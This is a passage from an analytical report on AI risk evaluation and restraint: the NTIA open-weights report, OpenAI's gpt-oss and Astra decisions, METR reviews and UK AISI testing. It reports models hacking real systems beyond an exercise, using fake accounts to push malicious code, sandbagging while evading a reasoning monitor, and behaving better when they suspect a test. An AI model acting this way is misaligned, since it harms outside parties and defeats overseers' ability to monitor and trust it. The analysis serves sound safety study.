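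The first revision took effect about two months before the main polyoma results appeared in print, so it relied mainly on the judgement of experts who had reviewed what was already known about bacteria. The polyoma results, which were the most direct test, came out in time to support the later steps in the relaxation.

There were other pressures to loosen the rules. Many biologists lobbied hard against bills in Congress that they thought would be worse than the guidelines. Genentech, founded in 1976 to make drugs with the new methods, announced in 1978 that bacteria had produced human insulin. American scientists also worried about losing ground to Europeans working under looser rules. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that these interests shaped how people used the evidence. For example, the Falmouth meeting dealt mainly with epidemics, but supporters of relaxation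 cited it as if it had also ruled out dangers to laboratory workers.

Wright's criticism is fair as an account of the politics, but the evidence was still good. It came from several fields and included an experiment whose result could have counted against looser rules. In the half century since, no known epidemic has come from this kind of work. It is harder to say whether the NIH would have tightened its rules as readily if the mice had fallen ill, because the evidence and the pressure both favored loosening them.

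Recombinant DNA was also an unusually easy risk to study. Scientists could feed the feared organism to mice in a sealed laboratory and see what happened. Nobody can run an equivalent test on a superintelligent system, and the closest substitutes are tests of much weaker models.

### The NTIA report on open-weight models

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A company that publishes them lets anyone download the model, run it privately and modify it. This helps researchers and small firms, but the company can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it. Users can also remove its safeguards by training it further. Officials feared that such models might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

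In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the question. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) held two public events and received 332 written comments. It reviewed existing evidence but ran no experiments. It concentrated on *marginal risk*, the danger that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models and other technology.

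NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to limit access to future models if the risk grew. It advised against restricting models that were already available.

The specialists at Falmouth had positive reasons to think that K-12 could not start an epidemic. NTIA, by contrast, found too little evidence either way, so its recommendation depended on its choice to put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, as Narayanan and Kapoor would. An agency that demanded proof of safety before each release could have read the same 332 comments and recommended restrictions.

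NTIA acknowledged the main weakness of its plan, which was that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. By then it could be too late, because nobody can recall published weights. NTIA also thought that quantifying the marginal risk would be extremely difficult even if analysts could predict future models' capabilities exactly. It recommended that the government monitor these risks, but admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of them and respond effectively.

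One of its suggestions was that the government measure how long abilities in the best closed models take to appear in open ones, which could partly solve the timing problem. If the lag were nine months, say, a dangerous ability in a closed model would give officials about nine months' warning. The warning would be useful only if they could act in that time, such as by fixing vulnerable software or persuading developers not to publish.

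Two years later, the federal government had acted more forcefully on closed models than on open ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an order of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly switched off both models for all its customers.

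The government could do this only because Anthropic still controlled the models. An order to withdraw an open model would leave every downloaded copy working. Decisions made before release therefore matter most for the models that are hardest to control afterward.

The White House then exempted open models from its voluntary system for reviewing advanced AI before release, and the system's text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release (Axios, *Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that the exemption seemed to exclude from review the models that worried Washington most, open releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In August, officials told the industry that they were considering extending the system to open models (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

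By mid-October, the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases, support for American open models and technical measures by American companies to stop rivals copying their systems. Much of this response addresses competition and copying, and it would do little to stop a criminal from downloading a model.

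Policy on open weights has therefore stayed close to NTIA's recommendations, but that is weak evidence that its report was the cause. Leaving open models alone was already the default and needed no finding to support it. A different administration made the 2026 decisions, under pressure from industry. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open weights less than two weeks before officials previewed the review system (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The report's main effect was probably to strengthen the case of people who already opposed restrictions.

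### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of a model called gpt-oss. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but knew people could train the refusals away. A test of the model as released would therefore have been misleading. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer.

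*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make an open-weight model. The company first trained a copy to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. It then used its best methods to give the copy extra training in biology and, separately, in hacking exercises. The imagined attacker had expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't have built such a model from scratch.

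OpenAI judged the results under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that sets out which abilities call for extra precautions. Its two main levels are High and Critical, and in biology a model reaches High if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below High, and with the best open models from other developers.

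In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In outside tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than a leading open model from DeepSeek. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. None of the models could break through the simulated computer networks without hints.

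According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area even after this training. OpenAI released the model. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings "contributed to our decision", so OpenAI may also have had other reasons.

This study's design is better than the usual practice of checking how often a released model refuses, but its results could err in either direction. OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model, so the study probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over other open models. Wallace and colleagues also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a more patient attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some of the margins of error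 were several points wide.

Comparing each release only with other open models can let risk build up in small steps. On most of the biology tests, some open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss, so publishing it seemed to add little danger. Every developer can reason this way. If ten companies in turn each release a model that scores three points higher than the last, the top score rises by 30 points, even though each release looked harmless beside the one before. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. A less careful competitor can also make a release easier to justify, because its models raise the scores against which new releases are compared.

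It's hard to know how much the study mattered to the decision. OpenAI had been preparing the release, and the result allowed it to go ahead. But a High result could probably have stopped the release, or at least delayed it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and the usual steps, such as refusals and monitoring, don't work on a model that attackers can download and alter.

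### OpenAI's delay of Astra

A year later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that its tests of Astra, a model still in development, could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

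OpenAI had already slowed down for another reason. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, some of its models had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded Astra, and an unnamed model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved, but the restrictions on it followed from both events.

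| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Still had its largest planned training run on hold, along with many smaller jobs |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
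| 1 September | Judged that Astra had reached Critical, and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities open only to selected testers at first |

The release came less than four weeks after the first warning. In that time, OpenAI restricted parts of the work on Astra but did not stop all of it. The restrictions still brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

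The two-week training pause is the clearest example of restraint in this case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes it to the Hugging Face break-in, not to the test results. The results did lead to the stricter rules of 7 August and contributed to the longer delays. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have responded to the same results more mildly.

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong but not entirely consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its full safety report, describes tests in which experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering any ideas. Within 29 hours, it broke into a web browser through previously unknown flaws. That version of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in only 12 more hours. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours,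 starting from an ordinary user's account. Irregular, an outside company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have cited those failures.

OpenAI kept Astra's Critical rating but released the model because it decided, on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. The decision was not based on new tests lowering the estimate of what Astra could do. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of cases when its usual safeguards were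 off, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added automatic monitoring that can stop the model in the middle of a task.

Some of OpenAI's other results weaken this case for release. Part of the monitoring relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told each model to deliberately do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor that read only this reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI stresses that Astra evaded monitors mostly when told to. Six days after the release, it added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. The UK AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing how well it evades monitoring while carrying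 out tasks.

People disagreed about whether the delay was long enough. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause, and reminded OpenAI that in 2025 it had promised to "halt further development" at the critical level until strong safeguards were in place. The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, welcomed the restrictions but noted that OpenAI had no interest in an extended pause and still meant to release Astra soon. OpenAI could answer that it held back the work that failed to meet its new rules and resumed it when the safeguards were ready. That reading of its promise is reasonable, but it lets OpenAI decide when the safeguards are strong enough.

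OpenAI's 2025 framework, as Fortune reported at the time, allowed it to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI didn't use this exception to justify releasing Astra, and defended the release on the strength of its safeguards instead. It may have had little temptation to use the exception, because it regarded Astra as the first of its models to reach that level and could still release it within weeks.

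### The same kind of test with opposite results

In both of its cases, OpenAI tried to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities and compared them with a level it had set in advance. The results helped to clear gpt-oss and held back Astra, as the objection to counting on better analysis would predict.

The Astra result also makes the gpt-oss result somewhat more believable, because it shows that OpenAI has applied its highest rating to its own product, somewhat to its own disadvantage. Before Astra, an outsider could reasonably have doubted that it ever would. A pass is better evidence of safety when the tests catch more of the dangerous models. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company's tests clear every safe model. If they also clear every dangerous one, the chance stays at 20% after a pass. If they clear half of the dangerous ones, a pass lowers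 it to about 11%, and if they clear only a tenth, to about 2%.

The example deserves limited weight because Astra was an easy case to judge. It had broken into real software in front of the company's own experts, just after other OpenAI models had attacked an outside company. A borderline result without a recent attack would better test whether OpenAI reports bad news about its models. OpenAI can monitor Astra and withdraw it, but it could not undo a mistaken release of gpt-oss. The decision to publish gpt-oss therefore needed stronger evidence than a decision to offer the same model as a closed service.

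OpenAI had little to gain from rating Astra as Critical, which makes that judgement easier to trust. Its judgements that gpt-oss was below High and that Astra's safeguards were sufficient both allowed it to release a product. Those two judgements may well be correct, but outsiders have the most reason to check them.

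## How to check a finding that the risk is low

Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests behind a claim that an AI model is safe enough. But they can ask how likely the analysis is to contain a mistake, why the risk is low and how long it will stay low, whether the tests could have detected a danger, and whether the people or AI systems involved were biased towards a particular answer.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

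Physicists had to think about mistaken analyses when they built large particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York state began work in 2000, some people feared that its collisions could create a small black hole, or a lump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. People had similar fears about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which started up in 2008. Physicists reviewed both machines and concluded that the dangers were negligible. One of their main arguments was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused equally violent collisions on the Earth and the Moon for billions of years without destroying either.

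Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a calculation like this gives the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. The argument may rest on a wrong theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic, and the chance of such a flaw is often much larger than the tiny risk that the reviewers report. The total risk is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

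Suppose the reported risk is one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01. That is about one in ten thousand, or a hundred times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so a better calculation that lowered the reported figure to one in a billion would barely change the total. Making a flaw less likely, or finding a separate argument for the same conclusion, would help more.

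A 2003 review for the Large Hadron Collider dismissed the danger from black holes because Stephen Hawking's theory predicts that such small ones would evaporate almost at once. Nobody had observed this evaporation, and a few physicists doubted it. The cosmic-ray argument also had a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed this gap with a separate argument that works even if Hawking was wrong. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes, and they have survived for a very long time.

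The chance that an analysis is flawed matters even for estimates of AI risk, which are rarely as low as one in a million. In the earlier example, the worried person put the risk at 24% and the sceptic put it at 3.5%. Suppose both read a review that puts it at 0.1%, think there is a 20% chance that the review is flawed, and would return to their old estimates if it were. The worried person's overall estimate is then 4.9% and the sceptic's is 0.8%, so with a threshold of 1% they still disagree about whether to slow down. If a second review reached the same result by an unrelated and equally reliable argument, the chance that both were flawed would be only 4%, and the overall estimates would fall to about 1.1% and 0.2%. A second review that used the same methods as the first would lower them much less, because both reviews could contain the same mistake.

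A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found serious problems with a survey used as evidence: the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen nothing else. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any public report of the model automating an important field.

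Anthropic took much longer to notice another mistake, which involved the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. Any risk analysis from those eleven months that assumed the filters were always on had a flaw that its authors didn't know about. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of this risk after discovering the gap, though the rating is still no higher than "low".

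The chance of a flaw also depends on who has been able to look for one. Any physicist could read Giddings and Mangano's argument and check it for errors. Most of the evidence about AI companies is harder to examine. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Anthropic's reason is sensible, since that evidence could speed up its rivals. But the redactions mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR was unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

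The science of AI risk is also young. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the usual alignment tests. So it would be very optimistic to put the chance of a flaw in a finding of low risk at 1%.

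### Why the risk is low, and for how long

A model may pose little risk because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, because it has no tendency to try, or because safeguards would stop it. The reason matters because a new model released within months can have far greater abilities than the last one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on all three. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including one used only internally, and considers the danger that they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic rates the overall risk as low. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm in many of the remaining cases.

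In October, METR published an outside review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess is also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They give less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

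Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If METR is right, its finding is a reason to keep using the July models. It provides little evidence about their successors, because it rests on the models' limited ability, which Anthropic and its rivals are working to overcome. Suppose today's model carries a 0.1% risk and each new model triples it. The next two models stay below a 1% threshold, at 0.3% and 0.9%, but the third reaches 2.7%. If METR had concluded that alignment training was working, its finding would have been more useful for predicting the next model's behaviour, although training that works on one model can fail on a more capable one.

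Anthropic already had a newer model by the time METR's review appeared. METR (2026) had recorded its observations of that model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 23 September, ten weeks after the cut-off date for the August report. It judged the model substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with answers that people can check, but still unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

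A developer can partly address this problem by specifying in advance when a finding will stop applying. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic extended this conclusion to future models, but only within a stated scope. Stating a scope is good practice if the scope depends on things that testers can measure, such as success on particular tasks. Outsiders can then also check whether the next model falls within it.

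However, measuring abilities is getting harder. To rely on a model's limitations, a developer needs an upper bound on what it can do, but a successful test only establishes a lower bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws in one study. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

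METR ran into a related problem in June 2026, when it tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) could not set an upper bound without more hard tasks. It still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. By November, the title of METR's next survey of public models described their research abilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of these abilities have also saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress.

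Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current methods cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities. That is right if an upper bound means a guarantee, but testers' failed attempts to draw out a dangerous ability are still some evidence of a limit. The evidence is stronger when the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would, as OpenAI attempted to do with gpt-oss. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a misaligned model could do harm during its training or while its developer uses it internally. A test on the finished model would come too late to prevent this, so someone deciding whether to train a more powerful model needs to forecast its abilities, which is harder than measuring those of the current model.

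### Whether the test could have detected danger

A model may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release and has found that they often suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

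A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure whether Mythos 5.2 acted on it by applying interpretability tools, which read some of what goes on inside a model, to transcripts from its automated audits. A judge then scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers can't tell whether the model would have behaved the same without it, a little worse, or much worse.

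As a pessimistic example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model misbehaves half the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, a single case has only a 2% chance of exposing it, and a pass lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 19.7%. A dangerous model would pass a hundred independent cases only about 13% of the time, so passing all of them would lower the probability to about 3%.

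Running more cases may not solve the problem, because the cases in which a model does not detect that it is being tested are probably unusual. They may be mostly dull requests that give even a dangerous model no reason to misbehave. If so, passing a hundred or a thousand of them would tell testers very little about what the model would do with a real opportunity to gain power.

The same doubt affects how to interpret a serious incident. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models have behaved better,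 but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the newer models realise they are being tested. The effects of improved training should carry over to ordinary use, but if the models behave better because they recognise the test, their behaviour in ordinary use may not have improved at all.

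To check a finding that the risk is low, developers could compare how the model behaves in matching cases in which it does and doesn't suspect a test. They could also use interpretability tools to weaken the internal signs of suspicion and run the same cases again. Or they could train some copies of a model to be dangerous and give them to testers who don't know which copies are which. OpenAI did something similar, on a smaller scale, when it told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it from a monitor. The share of dangerous copies the testers catch would indicate how far to trust a clean result for the real model. But copies with deliberately added flaws may be easier to catch than a model that developed its flaws by accident, so the share is likely to overstate how often testers would catch such a model.

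### Bias towards reassurance and towards alarm

An AI adviser can give a wrong estimate of the risk even if nobody has made a technical mistake, because somebody may have trained it to prefer one answer. Goldhaber expects developers to have an incentive to train away any concerns their models express about AI development. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes how a company might also introduce a bias unknowingly, by using something like its own profits as a training signal. A model trained this way might learn that users cancel their subscriptions when it worries them.

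Flattery is a different problem. A flattering adviser would reassure a chief executive who wanted to press ahead and alarm a campaigner who wanted a pause, leaving both more confident. Goldhaber compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves the patient's health rather than their wishes and also has duties to the public. Goldhaber also worries that groups with different advisers could diverge, so that some hold back while others race. Carlsmith's two rival countries, for example, could no longer cooperate if one country's adviser convinced it that racing was best whatever the other did.

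People who hope for a warning can introduce the opposite bias. Suppose a team builds an adviser because it wants governments to slow AI development. If an early version gives a low estimate of the risk, the team may assume that it is faulty and keep adjusting it, then stop looking for faults once a later version gives a high estimate. This can happen even if everyone is honest, because there is no quick way to find out which version was right. Forethought points out that it is often hard to say what good reasoning consists of, so people may trust an unreliable tool, and once they trust an early tool, it can be difficult to replace with a better one.

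Human reviewers have biases too. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

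These connections are a fair reason to want other reviewers too, preferably some without them. They are a weaker reason to dismiss METR's published findings, several of which are unwelcome to Anthropic. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible might even suspect METR of being biased toward finding danger, since its main work is looking for dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This could be very useful if Claude points out errors that people can confirm. But if Claude merely agrees with the assessment, that adds little evidence, because Claude is reviewing the conclusions of the company that trained it.

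People can test an AI adviser for many of these biases before they rely on it. One way is to score it on questions about AI that have since resolved and check whether it errs mostly in one direction. Suppose it gave a 30% chance to each of 60 unrelated harmful events. If 27 of them happened, instead of the expected 18, the adviser is probably too reassuring, since 27 or more would happen only about 1% of the time if its estimates were right. A good record on ordinary events is only weak evidence about rare ones such as a catastrophe, but an adviser that errs in one direction on small harms may well err in the same direction on large ones.

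Another test is to ask the same question from opposite sides. For example, a tester can ask the adviser how likely a one-year pause is to reduce the risk, then ask in a separate conversation how likely it is not to. The two answers should add up to 100%, so if they are 70% and 60%, the adviser is mostly agreeing with whatever answer the wording seems to suggest. The tester can also give the adviser the same evidence while claiming to be an executive in one conversation and a campaigner in another, or present the same test results as coming from the adviser's own developer and then from a rival.

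An adviser that tells everyone the risk is 0.1% would pass all of those consistency tests. To catch it, testers need invented cases with clear right answers, such as safety reports about fictional models, half of them plainly dangerous and half plainly safe. A good adviser warns about the dangerous models and clears the others. If it warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 80% of the safe ones, its warnings are nearly worthless, because someone who thought there was a 20% chance of danger should raise that only to 22% after hearing one. Testers with enough access could also compare versions of the adviser from before and after its final training, to see whether that training removed any concerns it used to raise. Advisers may recognise these tests, as other models do, so it is best to hide the invented cases among ordinary work.

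### Checking a finding that the risk is high

The same checks apply to a warning, but the possibility of a flaw usually changes a high estimate less than a low one. Suppose a review puts the risk at 20%, there is a 30% chance that the review is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 14%, which would still justify a long delay if the threshold is 1%. Even if a flaw meant there was no risk, a reader would have to be more than 95% sure that the review was flawed to bring the overall risk below 1%. A sceptic may well be that sure about an estimate based on a long chain of theoretical reasoning, but should then be able to say which step is likely to be wrong.

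A high risk can also be temporary. During AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to models on general release. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. The incident is therefore a strong argument against running such a model under those conditions, and a weaker one against using it with its safeguards on. It supports a longer halt to the extent that the safeguards might fail, or that later models might have the same tendencies and be better at evading the safeguards.

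Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, so its behaviour could be a false alarm if it would have left them alone had it known they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated copies of the exercise. The model's reasons for thinking that the people were simulated were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to believe that it is in a simulation.

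When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would also have a reason to behave well. Passing the test should still lower the estimated risk a little. Bad behaviour is stronger evidence, because a model that wanted to look safe would avoid it.

Bias towards alarm is the last thing to check. A company can gain from a frightening result that advertises how powerful its model is, and a safety organisation can gain attention and funding. However, Anthropic and AISI both had good reasons to play down what happened in the hacking exercise, because Anthropic's model had attacked strangers and AISI had given it the internet access that made the attacks possible.

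## Whether to back better analysis when the aim is restraint

An analysis can pass every reasonable check and still be useless to someone who would do the same thing whatever its conclusion. How much restraint an analysis produces therefore depends on what its users would have done without it.

### What a tool is worth to one decision-maker

The *value of information* is how much better a person can expect a decision to turn out if they see some evidence first. The example of the two possible worlds, with risks of 30% and 0.5% and a tool that is right 80% of the time, can be extended to calculate it. Suppose that a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, and that slowing down would be a loss of 5 and remove the risk. Slowing down is then the better choice if the risk is above 5%, which is the case for anyone who gives the high-risk world a probability above about 0.15.

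The sceptic, who gives it a probability of 0.1, puts the overall risk at 3.45% and goes ahead. With the tool, the sceptic slows down if a warning raises the estimate to 9.6% and goes ahead if a reassuring report lowers it to 1.3%. A warning has a probability of 0.26 and slowing down counts as a loss of 5, so the expected loss falls from 3.45 to 0.26 × 5 + 0.74 × 1.3, or 2.26. The tool's value to the sceptic is the difference, 1.19.

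A more cautious person gives the high-risk world a probability of 30%. Without the tool, this person slows down, at a loss of 5. A reassuring report would lower that probability to 3.4%, so with the tool they slow down only after a warning.

| Probability of the high-risk world | Choice without the tool | Expected cost without it | Chance of slowing down with it | Expected cost with it | Value of the tool |
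|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (sceptic) | Go ahead | 3.45 | 26% | 2.26 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 (cautious person) | Slow down | 5.00 | 38% | 3.98 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 (worried person) | Slow down | 5.00 | 100% | 5.00 | 0 |

The tool helps the sceptic and the cautious person about equally, but it makes the sceptic more restrained and the cautious person less so. It doesn't help the worried person, who would still put the risk at about 15% after a reassuring report. With these costs, the tool can change someone's decision only if they put the probability of the high-risk world between about 0.04 and 0.42. If the tool were right 95% of the time, the range would be about 0.01 to 0.77.

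### Good's theorem

Nobody in the table expects the tool to make their own decision worse. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that a rational person never lowers their expected payoff by looking at free evidence before deciding. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on the jockey and much else to one based only on the jockey, when both may be correct given their evidence. Good answered that a person who acts on the probability based on more evidence can expect to do at least as well. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

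The proof is short. Someone who decides without the evidence has to choose one action for all its possible results. Someone who looks first can choose a different action for each result, and can still choose the same one every time if that is best. Let f(j, k) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected payoff of action j after that result. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the expected payoff of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the expected payoff of choosing now. The two sides are equal if one action is best whatever the result, as slowing down is for the worried person. Otherwise, looking is strictly better.

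Good's theorem assumes that gathering information takes no time or other resources and doesn't affect what the decision is about. A tool that takes two years to build fails the first condition, because the danger may arrive in the meantime. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a claim about every informed decision, then discusses the proof's assumptions.

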